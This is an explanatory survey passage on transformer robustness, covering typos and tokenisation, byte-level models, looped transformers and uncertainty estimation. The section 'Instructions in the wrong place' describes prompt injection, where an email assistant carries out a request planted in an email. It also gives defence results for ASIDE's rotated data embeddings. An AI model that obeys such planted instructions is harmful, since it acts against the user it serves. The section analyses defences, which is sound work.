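*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a conventional model continued the prompt "The quick brwon" with "-out of the 1980s", while the paper's own model, which reads bytes, continued with the fox and the lazy dog. Unfinished words cause similar trouble. When a prompt ended in "jumps over the la", the conventional model just repeated "la", probably because "lazy" is usually one token and the model had hardly ever seen "la" followed by "zy" in training. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that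 a small flaw in the prompt can be enough to make a conventional model's output wrong.

### Tokens that training barely touched

Correctly typed text can also cause odd behaviour if it contains a token that was rare in training. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, sometimes from different text. A user name that occurs thousands of times in the text used to build the vocabulary may get its own token but almost never occur in the model's training data. The token's embedding gets useful updates only from texts that contain the token, so the embedding may stay close to its random starting values. When someone types the name, the later layers receive a vector they have not learned to use.

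Large vocabularies have many uncommon tokens. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, counted the tokens in collections of system prompts and in 50,000 user messages. Their figures imply that the prompts and messages together used about 68,000 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The remaining tokens are not necessarily undertrained, because many are for code or other languages and the model's training data was far larger than these samples. But a byte-level model needs only 256 embeddings for all possible text, and most of them get plenty of training.

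### Grouping bytes into patches

The drawback of bytes is that they make sequences longer. A Llama 3 token covers 4.4 bytes on average, so a model that processed every byte separately would need more than four times as many steps. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these extra steps by grouping the bytes into patches of varying length.

A small language model with 100 million parameters first predicts each byte from the text before it. The entropy of its predictions is high when the next byte is hard to predict. A new patch starts where the entropy exceeds a threshold or, in another version, where it rises sharply from one byte to the next. In "George R.R. Martin", only the "G" and the first "e" are hard to predict, so "G" is one patch and "eorge R.R. Martin" is another.

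A small transformer, the local encoder, reads the bytes and condenses each patch into one vector. A large transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns its output back into bytes. After a typo, the model still has access to all the correct letters. The next byte is probably harder to predict, which would start a new patch and give the large transformer an extra step there. However, typos still affect the encoder because it also adds learned embeddings for every run of three to eight bytes, and one wrong byte in the middle of a text changes 33 of those runs.

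Pagnoni and colleagues trained this model and a conventional one that uses Llama 3's tokeniser on the same 4.5 trillion bytes, about a trillion tokens. Both have 8 billion parameters and used the same amount of training compute. The table shows their accuracy on HellaSwag with altered text, and includes Llama 3.1, which had 16 times as much training data.

| HellaSwag text | Llama 3 tokeniser, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens | Byte Latent Transformer, 1 trillion tokens |
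|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| Capital letters with spaces between them | 45.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Missing characters | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Repeated characters | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 |
| Reported average of the altered texts | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

With equal training data, the byte model lost about 16 points on altered text, compared with 22 for the conventional model. But Llama 3.1, a conventional model trained on far more data, also lost only 16 points, so it was about as robust on this test. (The byte model's five scores average 65.1, not 64.3.)

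Training data made less difference on spelling tasks. The byte model spelled words out correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the conventional model trained on the same data. When asked whether a word contains a given letter, the byte model scored 55.9%, not much better than the 50% or so expected from guessing. Both conventional models scored 0%, probably because they did not answer in the expected format. The byte model was worse than a conventional model at deleting a specified word from a sentence, scoring 56.1% compared with 75.5%.

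Pagnoni and colleagues report that the design can generate text with up to 50% less compute, but that figure applies to patches of about 8 bytes. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained with patches of about 4.5 bytes, which saves almost no compute compared with Llama 3's tokens. They also lowered the entropy threshold for the standard benchmarks, which improved the scores but required more steps. Their compute formula leaves out the small model that places the patch boundaries. That model runs 100 million parameters on every byte, which would add roughly 6% to the compute needed to run 8 billion parameters once per patch.

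### Building words from bytes

Neitemeier and colleagues use a simpler rule and split text at spaces. A small encoder turns the bytes of each word into one vector. A large transformer, the backbone, uses these vectors to predict one for the next word, which a small decoder spells out byte by byte. A typo inside a word changes that word's vector, but the backbone still receives the same number of vectors. A missing or extra space would still change the split.

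If a text has $S$ bytes and $S_W$ words, the cost is roughly

$$S_W P_{\text{backbone}}+2(S+S_W)P_{\text{char}},$$

where $P_{\text{backbone}}$ is the number of parameters in the backbone and $P_{\text{char}}$ the number in each small module. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 690 words and 4,100 bytes. At the largest scale, the backbone has 9.2 billion parameters and each small module 55 million, so the cost is about 6.9 trillion parameter uses. The conventional model has 7 billion parameters and needs about 7 trillion. The compute is nearly the same, but the hierarchical model needs about a third more memory for its parameters.

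Neitemeier and colleagues trained both kinds of model at three sizes on the same 1.2 trillion bytes of English web text. The two kinds performed similarly on unaltered questions. The researchers then deleted, shuffled or randomised 10% of the characters in each word of the prompt, or put the whole prompt in capitals. The hierarchical model lost less accuracy with every kind of change and at every size. With capitals, the conventional model lost three times as much accuracy as the hierarchical one. On MMLU, one of the tests, the models had little accuracy to lose, because even the largest scored only about 32% and guessing scores 25%.

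The hierarchical model also adapted better to a new language. When Neitemeier and colleagues continued training on German, it scored higher on German tests and lost less of its performance in English. The conventional model took almost twice as long to process the same text because its tokeniser had learned its merges from English and broke German words into many small pieces. Splitting at spaces has limits too, since Chinese doesn't put spaces between words and code uses them differently from prose.

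### Fourteen tokenisers in otherwise identical models

Both designs change more than the encoding, so their results don't isolate the effect of the tokeniser. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokeniser, with the same architecture, training settings and mix of data in five languages. The vocabularies ranged from 259 tokens for ByT5, which reads bytes, to more than 256,000.

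To test the models, native speakers altered easy questions in realistic ways. For example, they typed "s" for "ş", as a Turkish user with an English keyboard would, and swapped letters that look identical but have different codes, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а".

ByT5 and TokenMonster were substantially more robust than the standard tokenisers. TokenMonster uses multi-character tokens rather than single bytes, but it looks ahead in the text and can revise an earlier split. Access to every letter may therefore not be the only way to reduce fragility. Spelling noise did more damage in the other languages than in English. All 14 models struggled with technical notation and with unusual Unicode formatting, such as letters inside circles.

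Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 for Gemma 2's tokeniser. ByT5's robustness is more impressive because it learned from less than a quarter as much text. The benchmark's roughly 5,000 samples are variations and translations of only 104 basic questions, so it covers a narrower range than a benchmark of that size could.

### Missing words and wrong letters

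Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared how quickly different models get worse as noise increases. They tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into a vector so that a program can compare meanings, and measured how well the similarities between vectors matched human ratings. If $q(\varepsilon)$ is this score when a share $\varepsilon$ of the words or characters is corrupted, they fit the curve

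$$\frac{q(\varepsilon)}{q(0)}=A\,e^{-k\varepsilon}+(1-A).$$

For all nine models, $A$ was about 1, so a single number $k$ describes how fast each model's score declines. When Tao and colleagues deleted words at random, $k$ was between 1.41 and 1.57, and all the models kept 63–65% of their original score with 30% of words missing. When they replaced characters at random, $k$ ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, and the models kept 51–63% of their original score with 10% of characters wrong.

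Character noise is more severe at the same rate, because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. Severity can't fully explain the difference, though, since the two cases just mentioned caused fairly similar average losses but very different spreads. Tao and colleagues attribute most of the difference to tokenisation. At a noise rate of 10%, one wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7. Models that shared a tokeniser also declined more similarly, although some came from the same family and so shared more than the tokeniser.

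Eighteen language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters showed a milder version of the same pattern when measured by how much noise changed their next-token probabilities. The standard deviation of that change across models was 2.0% of the mean for missing words and 4.8% for wrong characters.

### Is the training objective responsible?

Tao and colleagues argue that models degrade in similar ways because of their training objective rather than their architecture. To test this, they gave eight text encoders with different kinds of pretraining the same contrastive training, which moves the vectors of related sentences together and unrelated ones apart. When words were missing, the encoders' values of $k$ ranged from 2.1 to 9.7 before this training and from 1.41 to 1.57 afterwards, the same range as for the nine finished models.

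This is good evidence for the claim, but only for missing words. With wrong characters, the same training reduced the spread between models only from 29.7% to 13.0%, which is about the spread for missing words before training. The experiment also did not vary how text is encoded, because all eight encoders are transformers that read multi-character tokens.

Another experiment by Tao and colleagues counts against the broad version of their claim. They gave identical contrastive training to CANINE, an encoder that reads single characters, and to three encoders with ordinary tokenisers. When 10% of characters were wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its score and the others kept 49–55%. When words were missing, all four did about equally well. So the training objective can explain why encoders respond alike to missing words, but the encoding still matters for spelling errors.

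Training on misspelt text also helps. When Tao and colleagues included noisy sentences in the contrastive training of BERT, a standard encoder, it kept 59% of its score with 10% of characters wrong, up from 52%. That is still well below CANINE's 70%, though the training was not identical. These encodings would not necessarily prevent the repeated-word failure, which arises in attention.

### Instructions in the wrong place

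Correctly spelled text can still be unexpected because of its role. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find the date of a talk, and one of the emails contains a request addressed to the assistant. The assistant should treat the email as data, but it may carry out the request, a failure known as prompt injection. An ordinary transformer gives a word the same embedding in the user's instruction and in the email, so it has to work out from context whether the word is part of an instruction or part of the data.

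Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each token two embeddings. Instruction tokens keep the usual one, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees:

$$R(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,\dots)=(-x_2,\;x_1,\;-x_4,\;x_3,\dots).$$

ASIDE rotates the vector for each data token by 90 degrees, so (3, 1, 0, 2) becomes (−1, 3, −2, 0). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it, since their dot product is zero. Dot products between two data tokens stay the same, which preserves much of what the model learned about how words relate. Rotary position encoding rotates vectors by an amount that depends on the token's position, while ASIDE applies the same rotation to every data token. It adds no parameters. The software around the model has to label each piece of text as instruction or data, for instance by marking all emails as data.

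Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, without training against attacks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models without the rotation but with markers and a prompt to show which text was data. They measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction only when it is among the instructions. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 points, for example from 45.3% to 71.4% in Qwen3 8B. In that model, they also tried other rotation angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees, and 90 degrees worked best.

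The table shows percentages without and with ASIDE. The second column is the share of legitimate instructions the model followed. The last two columns are attack success rates, first for attacks hidden in documents and then for a harder test with injected text both before and after the data.

| Model | Legitimate instructions followed | Attacks in documents | Attacks before and after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
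| Llama 2 7B | 38.8 → 39.1 | 19.0 → 4.8 | 45.3 → 50.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.3 → 61.9 | 15.8 → 3.0 | 54.6 → 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 → 63.0 | 13.6 → 4.1 | 50.5 → 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 → 72.6 | 18.3 → 14.5 | 50.2 → 49.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.9 → 66.3 | 10.2 → 2.8 | 45.3 → 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0 → 25.3 | 11.1 → 0.5 | 24.3 → 10.8 |

With ASIDE, attacks in documents succeeded less often in every model. On the harder test, the average success rate fell from 45% to 36%, but almost all of that drop came from Qwen3 and Mistral, and the other four models barely changed on average. Mistral with ASIDE also followed far fewer legitimate instructions, which may partly explain why it followed fewer injected ones. When the attacker was the user, ASIDE lowered success rates by about 9 points on two benchmarks and by 3 or less on two others. All these tests used fixed attacks and a single exchange,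 so they don't show how well ASIDE would work against an attacker who adapts to it, or in a long conversation.

### Can the separation be perfect?

Pant and colleagues argue that no model can guarantee perfect protection if it handles instructions and data in the same stream of vectors. They define a model as having semantic-faithful control if its decisions about whether to refuse, use a tool or write to memory never change when someone rewrites untrusted text without changing its meaning.

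Their argument has three premises. One is that untrusted text influences the vectors from which the model computes its decisions, because attention gives that text some weight. Another is that the model has to infer from the vectors alone which text it can trust, and that the vectors of trusted and untrusted text overlap. If both kinds are equally common, even the best possible guess then has an error rate of

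$$\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two distributions do not overlap and 0 if they are identical. A distance of 0.9 gives an error rate of 5%. The remaining premise is that there are endlessly many ways to write the same thing, and training covers only a finite number of them.

Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore cannot guarantee correct behaviour on every rewording. Pant and colleagues also conclude that perfect semantic-faithful control is impossible, but this does not follow. A model that refuses every request has such control because its decisions never change, even if all its text passes through shared vectors. That model would be useless, but it shows that the lack of a guarantee does not mean a model must fail.

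The property is also narrower than it seems, because Pant and colleagues mainly apply it to changes of encoding, such as look-alike characters or meaningless additions. Adding a plainly worded request to an email changes the email's meaning, so a model could satisfy this version of the property and still carry out the request.

Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. But they require a mark of where text came from that outsiders cannot write, that survives every layer and that attention cannot alter. ASIDE meets the first condition as long as the software labels text correctly. It does not guarantee the other two, because it rotates the embeddings only at the input, and later layers can mix or undo the result.

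In practice, the models retain and use the mark. Zverev and colleagues found that a simple classifier told instructions from data more accurately in ASIDE's later layers than in those of the other models they compared. When they gave injected text the embeddings of instructions, ASIDE followed it almost twice as often. So ASIDE largely removes the overlap between instructions and data at the input, but the other two premises still apply. Data still influences the model's decisions, and the model learned how to treat rotated tokens from a finite set of examples.

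A firm limit therefore has to come from outside the model or from a stricter design, such as one that blocks attention from certain tokens. If a separate program decides which tools an email assistant may use, no email can give the model access to any other tools. An injected request could still make the model misuse a permitted tool or write a false summary.

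## Do repeated layers and discrete states help with harder problems?

A clearly written request can still be out-of-distribution because it is harder than anything in training. Suppose a model has learned to solve puzzles in which five people swap coloured balls up to ten times, then receives a puzzle with thirty swaps. A 12-layer transformer performs 12 attention steps in sequence, however long the puzzle is. Each layer processes all tokens at once, so the computation at one token position can't use a result computed at another position in the same layer.

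A layer can sometimes do more than one step of a problem. A network could handle 8 swaps in three steps and 32 in five by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pairs of pairs. But training on ten swaps does little to favour a method that also works for thirty, and a fixed number of layers will probably be too few if the puzzles keep growing. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on a harder problem without more parameters.

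### What unmodified models do

In *Attend or Perish*, Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on five simple procedures. The table shows the percentage of completely correct answers, first on new problems of the size used in training and then on larger ones.

| Task | Trained size | Larger size | Llama 3.2 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
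| Reverse a string | 1–10 characters | 11–50 | 95.8 → 53.8 | 99.0 → 21.8 | 96.9 → 6.0 |
| Add two numbers | 1–4 digits | 5–10 | 96.9 → 1.6 | 100 → 44.8 | 100 → 2.6 |
| Multiply two numbers | 1–3 digits | 4–6 | 86.0 → 0 | 56.3 → 0 | 89.6 → 0 |
| Keep track of stored bits | 10 commands | 11–100 | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 88.5 | 100 → 90.1 |
| Replace letters using a given table | 5 letters | 10–20 | 94.0 → 0.5 | 76.0 → 1.0 | 99.0 → 0 |

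The models usually got most of the individual tokens right, including 74–80% of those in the multiplications. But the longer an answer is, the less likely it is to be entirely correct. A procedure that is right 99% of the time at each step gets all of ten steps right in 90% of cases, and all of a hundred steps right in only 37%.

The benchmark does not show that too few layers caused these failures. Replacing letters takes one look-up per letter, so longer strings do not need a longer chain of reasoning, yet the models still failed. In string reversal, attention stayed sharp but moved to a distant, irrelevant token. When Spiegel and colleagues directly raised the attention weights on the right tokens, accuracy rose by up to 90 points. They suspect that the position encoding caused the problem, and extra layers would not obviously fix that.

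### A task that needs more steps as it grows

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that does require longer chains. The input is a list of equations in which some variables have given values and others are sums, differences or products of earlier variables. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The models trained on problems with up to 32 variables and were tested on problems with up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every variable was right.

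The proposed model combines four mechanisms. First, it applies one small block of layers repeatedly, with more rounds for graphs that have longer chains of dependence. Second, its training includes the right intermediate values. If a variable's depth is the number of rounds needed to reach it, the training penalty is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{i:\,\mathrm{depth}(i)\le t}\ell\big(WE_i^{(t)},\,v_i\big),$$

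where $E_i^{(t)}$ is the vector for variable $i$ after round $t$, $W$ turns it into a score for each possible value, $v_i$ is the correct value, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. After round 2, for example, the model should know every variable of depth 1 or 2, and it pays no penalty yet for the deeper ones.

The third mechanism is a discrete bottleneck. After each round, the model picks the highest-scoring value for each variable and replaces the variable's vector with a standard embedding of that value. It does the same for three other properties of each token, such as the variable's name. This helps by removing small errors before they add up. If the model stored values as points on a line and each round added an error of 0.2, a correct value of 8 would become 8.6 after three rounds, which is closer to 9. Rounding to the nearest whole number after each round would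 return it to 8 every time. A single error of 0.6 would still be rounded to 9, and the wrong value would then look the same as a correct one.

The fourth mechanism addresses such mistakes by occasionally replacing some stored values with wrong ones during training, so the model has to learn to detect and repair them in the next round.

### Two rounds on a small graph

Take six variables, with $a=20$, $b=2$, $c=6$, $d=a+b$, $e=b+c$ and $f=d\times e$. At the start, every variable's value is marked as empty.

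| Variable | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 20 | 20 |
| $b$ | 2 | 2 |
| $c$ | 6 | 6 |
| $d=a+b$ | – | 22 |
| $e=b+c$ | – | 8 |
| $f=d\times e$ | – | – |

Round 1 copies the given numbers to $a$, $b$ and $c$. In round 2, the block's first attention layer copies the names $a$ and $b$ to the place where the equation defines $d$. The second attention layer uses these names to find where $a$ and $b$ received their values, and copies those values, 20 and 2. The feed-forward network adds them. The block computes $e$ the same way in the same round, but it can't compute $f$ yet because $d$ and $e$ were still empty when the round began. A third round would give $22\times8=176$ for $f$, which leaves a remainder of 15.

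Altabaa and colleagues identified this division of labour in a trained two-layer block by changing one name or value at a time and recording which attention heads responded. The procedure does not depend on the size of the graph, so there is good reason to expect it to work on larger graphs.

### What each mechanism contributed

The comparison removes the mechanisms in stages.

| Model | Result as graphs grow |
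|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, trained on final answers | Fails beyond small graphs, even within the trained range |
| Fixed number of loops, trained on final answers | Slightly better, but fails in the same way |
| Ordinary transformer that writes out its steps | Near-perfect up to 32 variables, good up to about 40, then deteriorates quickly |
| Adaptive loops and intermediate values | Better than written steps, with a slow decline on larger graphs |
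| The same with discrete states | Much better on large graphs |
| The same with error correction | Near-perfect at every size tested, up to 128 |

Discrete states most clearly distinguish the models that perform well on large graphs from those that slowly decline. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that build up in the continuous vectors. The benefit of error correction is harder to isolate, because it appeared only when the block had four layers instead of two, and the best model with correction was also wider. One two-layer model without correction solved 99.98% of larger graphs, though Altabaa and colleagues picked it as the best of several training runs. Most of its few errors came from the arithmetic rather than attention.

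Of the four mechanisms, the repeated block and the discrete bottleneck are architectural, while the intermediate values and deliberately corrupted states are part of the training signal. The effects of architecture and training are hard to separate in this experiment because the bottleneck uses categories that the researchers chose for the task, and the intermediate labels teach the model what to store in them. The experiment also doesn't include a model that has adaptive loops but is trained only on final answers, so its results don't show how much the loop can do alone.

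### Loops without step-by-step labels

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) cover that missing case with the ball-swapping puzzle in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* They trained models on 2 to 10 swaps, with only the final positions as labels. The looped models ran one round per swap. The table shows how often each model placed all five balls correctly.

| Model | Layers applied to $N$ swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
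|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 layers | 7 | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, 12 wider layers | 12 | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Looped, 1 layer | $N$ | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Looped, 4 wider layers | $4N$ | 99.4% | 35.1% |

So the loop helps considerably without any intermediate labels, partly by using more computation, since the larger looped model applies 120 layers to a puzzle with 30 swaps. But on 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped models were close to guessing. This is much weaker than the near-perfect accuracy on graphs four times the trained size, which suggests that the training signal contributed a lot to the graph result, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

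The puzzle's format mattered even more than the size of the block. The results in the table use a single token for each swap and no position encoding. When Jung and colleagues instead wrote each swap as a short sentence, which is much closer to ordinary language, the one-layer looped model solved at most 0.3% of the puzzles with 11–19 swaps.

Both studies set the number of rounds using the known difficulty of the problem, but that difficulty isn't given with a user's question. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by choosing the number of loops at random for each training batch. Its models memorised invented facts and had to chain them, as in finding the spouse of the performer of a song. In an ordinary transformer, an early layer may hold the second fact, and the model cannot return to that layer after finding the first. A loop lets it use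 the same layers again.

Models trained with as many as eight loops on chains of up to 12 facts could follow chains of up to 19 when they ran extra loops at test time. All models struggled on longer chains when they ran only as many loops as in training. Extra loops did not help models trained with four loops or fewer.

### When more loops make the answer worse

Looping for longer can also make a model lose a correct answer. Kohli and colleagues found that the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer rose to a peak and then fell as the loops continued, a problem known as overthinking. Training with random loop counts slowed the fall but did not prevent it. A stopping rule helped by ending the loop only when the predicted probabilities had almost stopped changing and the model was confident. The rule included confidence because predictions could stop changing while the model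 was still unsure.

Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, give a condition under which extra loops are harmless. Let $z_t$ be the model's internal state after loop $t$, and let $\mu(z_t)$ be the distance it can move in any direction without changing the answer. If

$$\sum_{u\ge t}\|z_{u+1}-z_u\|<\mu(z_t),$$

then no number of further loops can change the answer, because the state will never travel far enough. For example, if the next movement is 0.4 and each one after that is half as large, the total is 0.8, and a margin of 1 is enough. If every movement is 0.05, the state may cross the same margin after 20 loops, even though the answer looked stable until then. The condition is similar to a certified radius, but it covers further computation instead of changes to the input. In practice, one has to assume that movements that have been shrinking will continue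 to shrink.

Small models trained with 16 loops were then run for longer. On addition problems with long chains of carrying, one design's accuracy fell from 95% at 32 loops to 5% at 128. On Sudoku puzzles with more empty squares than in training, extra loops raised accuracy from 19% to 34% in a model whose states settled. Removing the training penalty on movement in the last loop reduced this to 3%. So again, a change in training determined whether the loop was useful, even though the architecture stayed the same.

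Settling does not guarantee a correct answer. A variant without connections along the rows, columns and boxes of the Sudoku settled most strongly but solved no puzzles. Its answers were perfectly stable but wrong, as in the "goldfish" problem.

### Looped models trained on ordinary text

Evidence from language models is less encouraging so far. Viakhirev and colleagues applied their measurements to Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, and found that its states do not settle. They cite earlier tests in which extra loops gave Huginn only small gains that soon levelled off. Adding a training objective made the model stable on a digit-copying test, where accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, but extra loops still did not solve harder problems.

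But loops can improve ordinary performance. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares looped and ordinary models trained on the same data, which many earlier comparisons did not do. A looped model with 1.4 billion parameters came close to an ordinary one with 3.9 billion in mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, using the same computation per answer. The larger model remained better at knowledge and common sense, perhaps because repeating layers adds steps but no room to store facts. These standard benchmarks provide little evidence about performance on problems harder than those in training.

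Training a looped model can also take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times larger, according to a report cited in *Solve the Loop* (2026). *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports improvements from repeating layers of existing models without retraining them. But one version of its method divides a layer's usual update into several smaller ones meant to reach the same end point. That may make the result more accurate, but it doesn't give the model further steps of a procedure.

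The discrete bottleneck is even harder to transfer to text. In the arithmetic task, each variable has one of 23 values, and a program can supply the correct value for every round. Nobody has a comparable list of the states a model should pass through when processing a contract.

### Written steps as an alternative

A model can also get more sequential steps by writing them down, which is called chain of thought. Each written token becomes input for the next one, so a 12-layer model that writes 100 tokens goes through its layers 100 times. Writing also acts as a discrete bottleneck, because each pass must produce a single token before the next pass begins. Chain of thought requires no change to the architecture, and the model's own output determines when it stops.

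Loops have two advantages over writing out the steps. They can compute all variables of the same depth at once, whereas a written solution handles them one by one and may need more than a thousand tokens for 128 variables. They also keep the input the same length, while written steps lengthen it, which worsens the problems with position and dispersion. In the arithmetic task, some models that wrote out their steps copied the equations correctly but got the values wrong, and one wrong value causes errors in every value that depends on it.

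However, those were small transformers trained from scratch on fixed solutions, so their failure beyond 40 variables is weak evidence about large models that have learned to reason in writing. GPT-5, for example, did much better with reasoning switched on in the comparison of nine position encodings. The extra training for a looped language model would look worthwhile only if the model beat that kind of baseline, with the same computation, on problems harder than its training data.

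## Can a transformer signal that an input is unfamiliar?

A model that cannot solve a harder problem or recognise a cat in fog is still useful if it indicates that its answer may be wrong. An ordinary transformer has no built-in check for likely errors, so a warning must come from a side effect of the computation or from something engineers add to it.

### The default answer

Many researchers expect neural networks to give arbitrary and overconfident answers far from their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often drifts towards the best constant guess, which is the output with the lowest average penalty for a network that ignores its input:

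$$f^*=\arg\min_f\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f,y_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer to training example $i$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. For a classifier, the best constant guess is the frequency of each label in the training data. If 50% of a cat-breed classifier's training pictures show tabbies, 30% Siamese cats and 20% Persians, its predictions drift towards those same percentages.

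The explanation is that each layer responds more weakly to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. A layer multiplies a vector by a weight matrix and adds a fixed vector, the bias. After training, the matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the vectors of training inputs lie mostly along them. An unfamiliar input's vector lies partly outside these directions, so the product is smaller, and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. In the last layers, the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what a trained network would output if a late layer received no signal, and the result was close to the best constant guess.

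Suppose the cat classifier's biases alone give its three classes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, with "Persian" at 20%. If a clear picture of a Persian adds 4 to the Persian logit, the probability of "Persian" rises to 93%. If fog reduces the picture's contribution to 1, the probability is 40%.

The shrinking can still happen even though transformers rescale their vectors in every layer, because a vector of standard length gives a small product if it points in a direction that the matrix scales down heavily. Small convolutional networks with layer normalisation showed the same pattern. Direct evidence for transformers is thin. The only one tested was DistilBERT, a small text encoder, on product reviews from new users. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only reviews that DistilBERT misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection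 alone could have produced some of the drift.

There are also clear exceptions. When an attacker altered pictures of digits, the classifier's internal vectors grew and its output moved away from the constant guess. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant guess when the pictures were blurred, but it predicted higher and higher ages as speckled noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

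Even when the drift occurs, the default answer is cautious only if the labels are fairly balanced. If 99% of a clinic's training scans are healthy, the best constant guess is "healthy" with 99% confidence. The model could then give that same confident, possibly dangerous answer for a completely unfamiliar scan.

### Making abstention the default

A designer can choose the training penalty so that the default is to abstain. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained a network to predict the reward for every option. The program then picks the option with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns on average

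$$0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5,$$

while abstaining always earns 0. A network that drifts towards these averages therefore abstains. On four sets of pictures, the reward networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, and earned much more than ordinary classifiers.

The ordinary classifiers were an easy baseline to beat because they almost never abstained. With these rewards, answering is better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 80%, so a fairer baseline would abstain whenever its top probability is below 0.8. The experiment included a classifier with an optimal threshold, but its probabilities had been corrected using the unfamiliar test data. The reward networks came fairly close to it without that correction. All of these networks were convolutional. The method also has the same weakness with unbalanced labels. In the clinic, always answering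 "healthy" gives an average reward of 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95, so the default would be to answer.

### An output layer that responds to distance

An ordinary output layer computes each logit as a dot product, $h^\top\beta_k$, where $h$ is the input's final vector and $\beta_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$. Confidence therefore depends on how far $h$ is from the boundary between classes, not on its distance from the training data. If $h$ becomes ten times as long, the gaps between logits also grow tenfold, so confidence rises even if no training example is near $h$.

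Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, start from what a model should do if it knows nothing about the right answers to unfamiliar inputs. They prove that, under common ways of scoring probabilities, the best protection against the worst case is

$$p(y\mid x)=P(\text{familiar})\,p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)+P(\text{unfamiliar})\,\frac1K,$$

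where $p_{\text{train}}$ is what the model learned from its training data and $K$ is the number of classes. An unfamiliar scan should therefore get equal probabilities for "healthy" and "ill", however rare illness was in training.

Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process or SNGP, approximates this with two changes to the network. One keeps distances meaningful inside it. A classifier of cats and dogs has no reason to keep X-rays apart from cats, so it may give both nearly the same final vector, and no output layer could then tell them apart. Spectral normalisation prevents this in networks whose layers compute $x+g(x)$, provided that it gives $g$ a Lipschitz bound $\alpha$ below 1. After $L$ such layers, the distance between two inputs satisfies

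$$(1-\alpha)^L\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;(1+\alpha)^L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

With 12 layers and $\alpha=0.1$, distances stay between 0.28 and 3.1 times their original size. With $\alpha=0.9$, the lower limit is a trillionth of the original distance, which is too small to be a useful guarantee.

The other change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby inputs get similar outputs and uncertainty grows away from the data. It measures the similarity of two final vectors by $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. To save computation, the layer first turns $h$ into $D$ random features,

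$$\Phi(h)=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh+b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are random numbers that stay fixed. The dot product of two such feature vectors approximates the similarity. The logit for class $k$ and its variance are

$$g_k=\Phi^\top\beta_k,\qquad v_k=\Phi^\top\Big(I+\sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\Phi.$$

The sum runs over the training examples, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model assigns to class $k$ for example $i$. Each example reduces the variance for inputs similar to it. To get the final probabilities, the program draws logits from a normal distribution with this mean and variance, applies softmax to each draw and averages the results.

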